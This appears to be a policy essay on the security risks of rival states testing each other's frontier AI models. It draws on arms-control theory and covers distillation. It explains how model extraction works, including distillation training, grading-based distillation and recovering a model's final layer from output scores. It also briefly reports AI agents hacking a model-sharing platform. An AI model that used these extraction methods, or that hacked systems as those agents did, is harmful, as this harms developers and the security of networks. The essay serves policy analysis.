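# The security costs of letting a rival state test one's frontier AI models

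## What it would mean for a rival to test a model

Mutual testing, in which two rival states test each other's AI models, is one way to check that both are keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. Testing requires access to a model, which can show a rival how the model works, what it can do, or even enough to copy it. The main case is the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models in the world. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge.

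Suppose two rival governments have agreed that no model may give usable help with a biological weapon. Months later, one asks to test the other's newest model, which is still unreleased. Even if the second government has kept the agreement and wants it to last, it must decide what the testers may see, for how long, and what they may take home.

### What the testers would run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly over weeks or months until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can run and test these open-weight models without permission. The difficulty lies with closed models, whose developers keep the weights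 and set the terms of outside access.

A behavioural red line is an agreed limit on what a model may do or be able to do, such as the ban on help with biological weapons. An inspector can check a limit on how many advanced chips a country may own by counting them, without running any model. Counting chips can't verify the ban on weapons help, because the number used in training gives only a rough idea of a model's general ability and very little idea of whether it can explain how to grow a particular pathogen. Reading the weights does not help much either, because no one can yet reliably work out what a model knows from hundreds of billions of numbers. The training data would be better evidence, but a model can piece together things that no single document in its data spells out. The most direct check is to ask the model for the forbidden help and examine its answer.

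An evaluation is an organised version of that, with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. For the weapons limit, the tasks might cover the steps at which an untrained person usually gets stuck, and biologists might grade whether each answer would get that person further than a textbook would. The two governments would have to agree on the tasks, the grading and the pass mark, because "working help" has no precise meaning until they do. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this step, turning a governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, as a large part of the work. It discusses three complementary approaches to the checking itself (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based) and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

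Even a well-made evaluation provides limited evidence. If testers give a model 300 prompts of one kind and none produces a forbidden reply, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for such prompts is below about 1%. (A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 independent prompts without a failure about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.) That is little assurance when a determined user can ask a thousand times, and the figure covers only the kinds of prompt that the testers thought of. Serious testers therefore want many queries, of many kinds, over a long period, while the owner would prefer to limit all three.

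### Seven levels of access

"Testing the model" can mean very different things. In rough order of how much each opens up:

1. Published results only: the tester reads the scores and safety reports that the developer chose to publish, and runs nothing.
2. Queries to the released product: the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as any customer does, with every refusal and filter in place.
3. Queries to an unreleased model: the tester sees the same kind of exchange, but with a model whose abilities the developer has not yet shown to the world.
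4. Queries to a safeguards-off version: the developer has removed or reduced the refusals and filters, so the tester sees what the model can do when nothing holds it back.
5. The model's written reasoning and internal activity: the tester reads the working text that the model produces before its answer, and the numbers that pass through it as it computes.
6. Permission to retrain it: the tester trains the model further on examples of its own choosing and sees which abilities appear and which refusals disappear.
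7. The weights: the tester holds the model itself and can do all of the above, out of the developer's sight.

Levels 2 to 4 are all forms of query access, in which the tester can send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its weights. The order is not strict, because a developer could let a tester retrain a model remotely without handing over the weights, and might reasonably prefer that to exposing the model's internal activity.

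The level of access testers need depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits only what products on the market do, level 2 provides much of what they need, and a rival can often buy that access with a credit card. But the model in the example is unreleased, and the strongest models may stay unreleased for some time. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times described Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as locked up because it was too powerful and unpredictable. An agreement that covered only released products would have left out Mythos, the model that most alarmed both governments.

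A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but trained to refuse. The difference matters a great deal to a rival state, because the developer's government could order the developer to switch the refusals off. If the testers fear that government's own weapons programme rather than the developer's ordinary customers, a refusal at level 3 proves almost nothing. They then have good reason to ask for level 4, which means asking a rival for a version of its best model with the protections removed.

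### What the owner could lose

The most obvious loss is the model's weights. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A copy costs almost nothing to make, leaves the original in place, and spares the thief the expense of training. The owner cannot get the copy back through a later agreement. Only the last level on the list involves handing over the weights deliberately, but any visit to the place where the model runs gives a skilled visitor a better chance of stealing them.

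A rival could also learn how a state's developers designed the model, what data they chose, and what they did to the model after its initial training. These methods are valuable even to someone who never obtains the model. A good method also improves the thief's next model, whereas stolen weights lose value as newer models appear.

A tester can gain a model's abilities without accessing its weights. It can copy some of them by training its own model on the tested model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Lim and Kok report that on September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this sort, and that China called the accusation groundless. A tester can also use the abilities while its access lasts. According to the Los Angeles Times, people across industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government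 databases and financial institutions. A rival given a few weeks of access to such a model with its safeguards off could spend part of that time looking for weaknesses in the owner's networks, under the pretext of testing whether the model can find any.

Finally, a state fears revealing how far ahead or behind it is. The American and Chinese governments both use this information in bargaining. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in past American dealings with Beijing, over trade and cybersecurity, in which China presents itself as behind and obtains concessions on that ground. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the newspaper that China's lag in AI is real and that it did not choose to fall behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described Americans who find this hard to believe and wonder whether China's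 stated interest in everyday applications hides a programme to build a model that can do any intellectual task a human can. Tests of China's closed models would help to settle the argument, which gives Washington a reason to want them and Beijing a reason to hesitate. Washington also has reason to be cautious about tests of American models, because they would show China how far ahead American laboratories are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

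This knowledge is also the hardest of the four to protect. A developer can keep its weights on its own machines and hide its methods fairly well, but a tester allowed to ask an unreleased model hard questions will soon have a fair idea of how it compares with models from the tester's own country.

### Where the official talks stand

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, but for most of that time they made little progress. Four participants in a 2024 meeting in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the talks to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They would be just as suspicious of a request to let Americans test a Chinese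 laboratory's newest model, and would have better reason to be. The two governments did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Interest revived in 2026, first because of Mythos and then because of a run of incidents, including a July attack in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 20 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides left chip export controls out of the talks. Days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a communication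 channel for incidents. The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

An alert channel requires much less of a state than testing does. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not need to establish strategic trust first. That seems right, because each government decides for itself what to report, whereas under mutual testing the rival would find things out on its own.

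Each government also set limits on where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further exchanges with Washington but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

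In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to testing. Each government would describe how it tests its own models, but neither would get access to the other's. The exchange could still be useful groundwork, because two states that score answers differently could disagree about whether a model passed the same test.

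Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on November 18 and 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. On November 20, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how it would work. Also on November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but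 offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Testing a model would not check the promises on nuclear command and military decisions, because those promises concern how people use AI. Whether an officer must approve a strike depends on the procedures and equipment around the model, and the same weights could be used in a system that requires approval or in one that does not. A ban on AI help with biological weapons, by contrast, would concern the model itself.

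No agreement letting either government test the other's closed models was publicly known by late November 2026. The September announcements and Bessent's speech included no proposal for one, according to press reports, but officials held much of the discussion in private, so an offer could have gone unreported. Such an offer would run against current American policy. On November 16, the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Private companies hold most of these models. Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system does not include companies, but a testing agreement would be hard to carry out without them because the weights are on their machines.

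## Why inspection that reassures also exposes

The United States and China have no agreement to test each other's AI models, which is unsurprising because states seldom limit their weapons by treaty. In 2016, states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries, some 2.2% of world output, largely free of agreed limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rivals don't agree to arm less, keep the same balance of power and save the money. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole one, because a state that means to comply could let inspectors go wherever they like, and then neither side would need to trust the other.

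They argue that inspections are risky because they reveal more than compliance. A visit that confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Information that proves compliance can also help an adversary, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff.

### How the model works

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could secretly acquire a forbidden weapon, and the other wants to know whether it is trying to. In the case of AI these are the owner of a model and the tester. The two are bargaining over something they both want, such as territory, and each round goes like this:

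1. The tester makes an offer or takes a costly step against the owner, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly step ends the bargaining.
2. The owner decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If the owner accepts, it may secretly pay for a weapons programme, which has a small chance of succeeding in any one round.
4. If there is a programme, the tester may find out about it before the next round, and is more likely to do so with inspectors in the country.

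Admitting inspectors can also improve the tester's prospects in a later conflict and worsen the owner's. Without a deal, the owner therefore keeps inspectors out and tries to build the weapon, and the tester either tolerates this or responds. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the owner's secrecy protects everything else inspectors could learn, not the programme's existence, which the tester already assumes. A refusal to admit inspectors is thus weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

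In a deal, the owner gives up the weapon and the tester makes more generous offers in return. Such a deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

τ is the chance that the tester detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in one round, and k is the programme's cost. W is the owner's expected payoff once it has the weapon, P is its expected payoff if the tester catches and punishes it, and δ discounts future payoffs. S is the surplus, the total that the two states gain from the deal. The left-hand side is the reward the owner stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The owner loses it if the weapon works, which the tester can see (λ), or if the tester finds the programme while it is still unfinished (τ(1 − λ)). The right-hand side is the temptation to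 cheat. Better detection makes the left-hand side larger, so the owner would cheat if inspection fell below some minimum level.

The deal must also meet a security requirement:

1 + δE(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E(τ) is what the tester could get by turning on the owner while its inspectors are still inside, and it rises as inspection becomes more revealing. R is what the owner could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The current round is worth 1, and all rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ). If what the two states could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than the deal's total value, no division of that value will keep both of them in it. This sets a maximum level of inspection. An agreement that relies on inspectors can exist only if the minimum level of inspection is no higher than this maximum.

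The model implies that if inspection leaked nothing useful, some deal would always be possible, however tempted the owner was to cheat and even if detection were imperfect. The obstacle is that the tester cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. In a version where both states can arm and inspect each other, Coe and Vaynman find that no deal exists if the tradeoff is too severe for either one. Mutual testing could therefore fail because of one side's secrets, even if the other side had almost none.

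AI fits the model imperfectly, and mostly in ways that make a deal harder. In the model, a successful weapons programme becomes known at once, because the owner wants to bargain with its new strength. A government whose AI system could help to design a pathogen might prefer to keep that secret. The model also has no false alarms, but a grader may well mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain. The tester in the model exploits what it has learned by starting a conflict, which ends the deal. A state that picked up a training method while testing a rival's AI system could use it at home and go on testing.

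### An example with invented numbers

Because of that last difference, the simplest approach is to treat the leak as a loss that the owner bears whether or not the deal survives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the deal is worth 10 to the owner. Cheating would bring it 30 if nobody noticed, but it would lose 20 if the tester found out. At a 60% chance of detection, the expected gain from cheating equals the expected loss (0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20). The owner will therefore comply if the chance of detection is at least 60%, and will agree to testing if it loses no more than 10 from the leak.

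| Access | Chance of detecting a breach | Cost of the leak, ordinary model | Cost of the leak, model that can break into networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Queries to a safeguards-off version | 70% | 8 | 15 |
| The weights | 95% | 40 | 60 |

With the ordinary model, letting the rival query a version with its safeguards off satisfies both states. Testing only the released product would miss too much, and handing over the weights would cause the owner a security loss four times the value of the deal. With the model that can break into networks, no level of access satisfies both states. Queries to the safeguards-off version still detect enough, but the owner's security loss from them is now 15, which is too high for it to accept.

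A deal can also fail even if the leak stays the same. If successful cheating were worth 80, inspectors would need an 80% chance of detecting it, which they would have only with access to the weights.

The tester could offer to compensate the owner for the leak. A payment of 6 would make the deal worth 16 to the owner, just enough to cover a loss of 15 from the leak. But this works only if the owner expects the payments to continue after the tester has learned what it wanted. An obvious way to compensate China would be access to advanced chips, which the two governments left out of their September talks.

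### How good the historical evidence is

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office also guarded him, while Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him and reportedly using inspections to help. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

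The recordings are good evidence of what Iraq feared. For most of the rest of their account, Coe and Vaynman rely on one 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz. Their claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the tradeoff is speculative, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States, which was already supporting coups, might have invaded for reasons that no inspection could remove.

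The period between the world wars provides better evidence, because British officials set out their reasons in private papers. The naval treaties of Washington and London limited large warships without any inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because a factory making civil aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections. The Admiralty thought some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and its head worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Part of the fear was that France, a friendly power, would realise that Britain could not honour its promise to defend it against Germany. However, France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, and the powers could have disagreed over that aim even if the inspections had been harmless.

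The Cold War cases compare failed talks with later successes. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, while the SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile launchers without anyone's permission. According to a footnote in the appendix, the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. In 1987 the two sides accepted inspectors in a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. By then, negotiators had narrowed what inspectors would see, and Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide disorder in the armed forces. The second reason complicates the theory, because it means that the severity of the tradeoff depends partly on whom a government believes.

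Coe and Vaynman point out that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how much arming took place in the races, not how much of it the tradeoff caused. A harder test of the tradeoff's effect would be to look for rivals that had little to fear from inspection and still failed to agree. The cases do show that officials in very different governments worried about the tradeoff and sometimes turned down inspections because of it, which is enough to take it seriously for AI.

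### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman expect a severe tradeoff when a weapon closely resembles something civilian or sits close to other secrets. Later research on dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, turns this into two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, because inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart. The second is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, because what inspectors learn about one use of a widespread technology also tells them about many others.

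Nuclear technology has only one of these problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but a visit reveals little about the rest of the country's military or economy. Spacecraft came to have both problems. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armies and companies depended on satellites. The superpowers tried repeatedly to ban anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 and failed.

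AI models look more like spacecraft, because the same capabilities have both civilian and military uses. Knowledge of how a virus infects cells can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software can help repair them or break in. The same model may also write code for a bank and plan supplies for an army, so a tester who measures how well it finds flaws learns something about its value to both the bank and the army.

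A behavioural red line makes the problem smaller, though, because testers only have to determine whether a model does the things negotiators have listed, not whether it is civilian or military. The history of spacecraft is therefore a stronger argument against a treaty on military AI in general than against tests for one or two narrow abilities.

### The leader's secrets and the follower's

The two sides would lose different things. A tester from the leading state would mostly see methods that the leader already has or has moved beyond, while a tester from the trailing state would see how to catch up. The trailing state mainly risks its bargaining position, which could suffer whether tests show it to be weaker than it claims, like Britain with its empty cupboard, or stronger.

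The CIA tried to work out this kind of balance in a 1951 study of mutual arms inspections, described in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman, and the overall result was mixed. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, because Soviet intelligence then knew little about it. It expected the United States to gain more from incidental information about the economy and the state of equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. For AI, too, a leak is worth most to the side that knew least beforehand, which need not be the follower in every respect. For instance, if a follower's companies publish the weights of many of their models, the leader can already test those models and would learn from inspections only about the ones the companies hold back.

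A leader's secrets also lose value quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. At that average lag, a rival that saw a closed model's new ability on the first day would learn of it at most about four months sooner than if it waited for an open-weight model to match it. A rival admitted after three months would gain about one month. This favors delaying the more intrusive tests, but a three-month delay could also let the owner use a forbidden ability for three months before the testers arrived.

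The four-month estimate has limits. It is an average across many abilities, and the one that a treaty forbids may spread more slowly, especially if developers keep it out of the models they publish. An unreleased model also has a longer head start than a released one. The lag arose while companies were guarding their secrets from one another, so it would shrink if testing leaked much.

There is a reasonable case for a leading state to accept mutual testing anyway. It would learn of a dangerous foreign model before release, in time to prepare defences or object. It could also reassure a rival that might otherwise race harder out of fear. In exchange, it would give up part of an advantage that was going to disappear within months.

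The state leading in AI might refuse mutual testing because it would have to open its own laboratories too. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. According to the same appendix, Washington had sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. A public offer of mutual testing would therefore be weak evidence of either government's intentions until the other accepted it.

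American officials seem more likely to refuse than to allow the most revealing kinds of access, at least while they regard their country's lead in AI as itself a defence. There is a stronger case for allowing queries to a model that is days from release, because the owner is about to show most of the model's abilities to the world anyway.

### Doubt, and how much testing is enough

A partial arrangement may not be stable. In August 2026 Mark Daley described a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying narrows access, which leaves more room for doubt. Critics then demand more access, which looks like further evidence of spying. Something close to this happened in Iraq, where each new request made Baghdad more afraid and its refusals made Washington increasingly suspicious. But the loop can stop. In the missile talks of the 1980s, both governments settled for less than full access and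 signed an agreement.

Whether the critics can be satisfied is partly a political question, because tests always leave some risk and somebody has to decide how much to accept. Nancy Gallagher, a scholar of arms control, argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Engineers can estimate that a set of tests would catch a breach 70% of the time, but whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missed breach would do and how far one trusts the other government. People who agree about the engineering will disagree about both. Much of the US Senate's debate over the SALT II treaty in the late 1970s was about whether the government could detect Soviet cheating.

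Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics matters but think the tradeoff is more fundamental. If inspection posed no security risk, a government could adopt whatever level its most suspicious politicians demanded, and the dispute would end. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that some level of inspection would satisfy those politicians. Opponents of a treaty may ask for more testing because they know the other side will refuse it.

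### Whether better technology removes the problem

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) finds that better instruments can only partly solve the problem of letting testers see what they need and nothing else. The technology that helps most works without the other side's consent, as satellites do. It adds no new exposure, because the rival would be watching anyway. Nothing comparable exists for a closed model, since satellite images of a data centre can't show what the model inside would output when asked about a pathogen.

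Instruments that need consent have to offer what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning limits on what the tool collects and a way to prove to the other side that the limits hold. A fixed camera does fairly well, since both sides can check where it points and how sharp the picture is. A human inspector does worse, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't find out what the inspector remembers. Likewise, the host can't find out what a tester remembers after a week of questioning an unreleased model.

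Using AI for monitoring may make this worse. The inspected state would struggle to judge what a rival's system could infer from scraps of harmless-looking data, and the rival would not want to explain, because that would reveal its own methods. New technology can also make cheating easier to hide, in which case the testers need more access.

Some of the exposure would remain even with a perfect instrument. Vaynman considers the tradeoff immutable when the fact that proves compliance is also the fact an enemy wants. For example, a treaty that requires a state to list its bases for inspection also gives its rival a list of targets. How much this matters for AI depends on how negotiators word the red line. If a model must lack a certain ability, a compliant owner reveals only that the model lacks it, as the owner had already promised. If the model may have the ability but must refuse to use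 it, the testers may have to see the ability to test the refusal, which would show the rival what the model can do.

Engineers can reduce some of this exposure. Vaynman suggests that rivals build the monitoring tools together from the start, so that each understands what a tool can and cannot record. American and Soviet experts did this even when relations were tense. Joint work on tests for AI models would itself expose information, though on a smaller scale, because each side's suggestions would show the other which dangerous abilities it already knows how to look for.

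## What a tester can copy by asking questions

A tester with query access can save a model's answers and use them to train another model, a technique called distillation, without seeing the original model's weights. American AI companies already complain that Chinese rivals do this by posing as customers. A testing agreement would let a rival query models openly, possibly including models that no customer has seen.

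### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The process usually goes like this:

1. Engineers collect prompts, such as programming problems or questions in chemistry.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and record its answers, along with its written reasoning if they can see it.
3. They throw out the bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
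4. They train the student to reproduce the text that remains.

In the last step, a computer adjusts the student's weights to make this sum smaller:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer (a token is a word or part of one), and p is the probability the student gave that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum is large when the student gave the teacher's answer a low probability. Training on many answers makes the student write more like the teacher, even without access to how the teacher produced them.

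A tester can also ask a model to grade answers rather than write them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a set of criteria. Another model can then learn by trial and error, using Claude's grades as its reward, without copying any answers.

A tester who trains a model on another model's answers can copy its style more easily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the copies had closed little or none of the gap. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not what it knew. A copy can learn a method well if it sees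 many worked examples and already has the background knowledge, but it can't learn a fact that appears in none of the transcripts. Refusals don't transfer reliably either, so a copy may have an ability without the original model's protections.

If a model fails a test of whether it will help with biological weapons, the transcripts contain working answers to hard questions about pathogens, which a weapons programme would want to train a model on.

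### What Washington alleges and Beijing denies

The fullest official accusation came on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA (which helps to defend civilian networks) and the FBI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

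According to the agencies, the companies wanted to copy abilities in reasoning, software engineering, mathematics and carrying out long tasks with tools. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development work and judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

The advisory leaves much unproven. Its company-by-company account lists models and abilities but includes no logs or sample exchanges that an outsider could check. Some details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These may be errors in a summary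 of better evidence that the agencies keep secret. The agencies also say only that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and do not accuse it of ordering them.

It is also unclear how much the copying helped. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains. It cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

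China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations on September 9 as baseless in fact and in law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models extensively. It also objected that American security agencies were using state power to protect a few companies' commercial interests and endorsing unfair terms that exclude customers by country. It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said that China was still willing to discuss AI between governments. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to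 its own technological strength, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. American critics would answer that the difference is permission. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

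The ministry's reply does not address the allegations against particular companies. So the two governments disagree partly about what happened and partly about whether it would be wrong, and the second disagreement would matter more to a testing agreement. A state that considers it normal to train on another model's answers might see nothing wrong with training on test transcripts. An agreement would have to forbid such training explicitly, and a breach would be hard to prove.

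### How much a test would yield

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic's later *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

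Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and SCSP notes the same about the earlier ones. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, using technical data about the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. But it competes with the laboratories it accuses, and in its February post it used the findings to argue for chip export controls.

Suppose two governments agree on 10,000 tasks and run each one ten times, because a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt. The tester would come away with 100,000 transcripts. That is about 0.6% of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post, but The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google regarded a single campaign of just over 100,000 requests as a massive attempt to clone Gemini.

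| Collection of exchanges | Size | The invented test as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 0.07% |
| Three laboratories together, reported in February 2026 | over 16 million | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 | 67% |
| One campaign against Gemini | over 100,000 | about 100% |

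Research on small training sets is even more worrying, because it suggests a tester may need only about a thousand questions. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with about 59,000 questions and picked out 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well made. They recorded a Google model's reasoning and answers to these, then trained an open-weight Alibaba model on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The trained model solved 15 of 30 competition mathematics problems, up from 8 before training. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random raised the score only to 11, while training on all 59,000 raised it to 16.

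The invented test has ten times as many distinct tasks as that training set. Its designers would also want difficult, varied and well-made tasks, since testers learn little about a model's limits from easy or repetitive ones. A good test is therefore likely to make good training data, even if nobody intended it to.

Still, the result doesn't mean that a thousand transcripts would let a rival catch up. The Alibaba model had already learned most of the mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering. Leading developers in both countries now train their models to do that, so the same examples would help them much less. In later work, *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues (2025) found that a small model kept improving as they expanded its training set to 1.2 million reasoning examples.

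Anthropic's September report, by contrast, says the company's research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. It also says that a distilled model can help in achieving dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects, because the model acquires general reasoning. Anthropic gives no data for either claim. If the second is right, restricting a test to a narrow subject wouldn't protect the owner, since answers about pathogens, for example, would also teach the rival's model to reason better about software.

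On this evidence, 100,000 transcripts seem unlikely to be enough to reproduce a frontier model. They could plausibly improve a strong model at the kinds of task in the test, especially if its developer was only slightly behind and lacked good examples rather than basic knowledge. The leading Chinese companies fit that description fairly well.

### What answers reveal about design

A rival might also want to know how the developer built the model, and queries have revealed some of this. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

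Before producing each token, a language model computes a list of h numbers, typically a few thousand. Its final layer converts these into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because only h numbers determine all the scores, the lists of scores can vary in at most h independent ways. The researchers collected more than h lists of scores and used simple algebra to count the independent directions among them, which gave them h, a basic measure of the model's size. From the same lists they could work out the final layer itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

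The researchers also found h, which OpenAI had not published, for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering the model's whole final layer would cost under $2,000. But one layer is a small part of a model and can't run without the others. The method relied on token score information that the companies' interfaces gave customers at the time. OpenAI and Google restricted those interfaces after the researchers alerted them. An owner who gives testers only text would avoid this leak.

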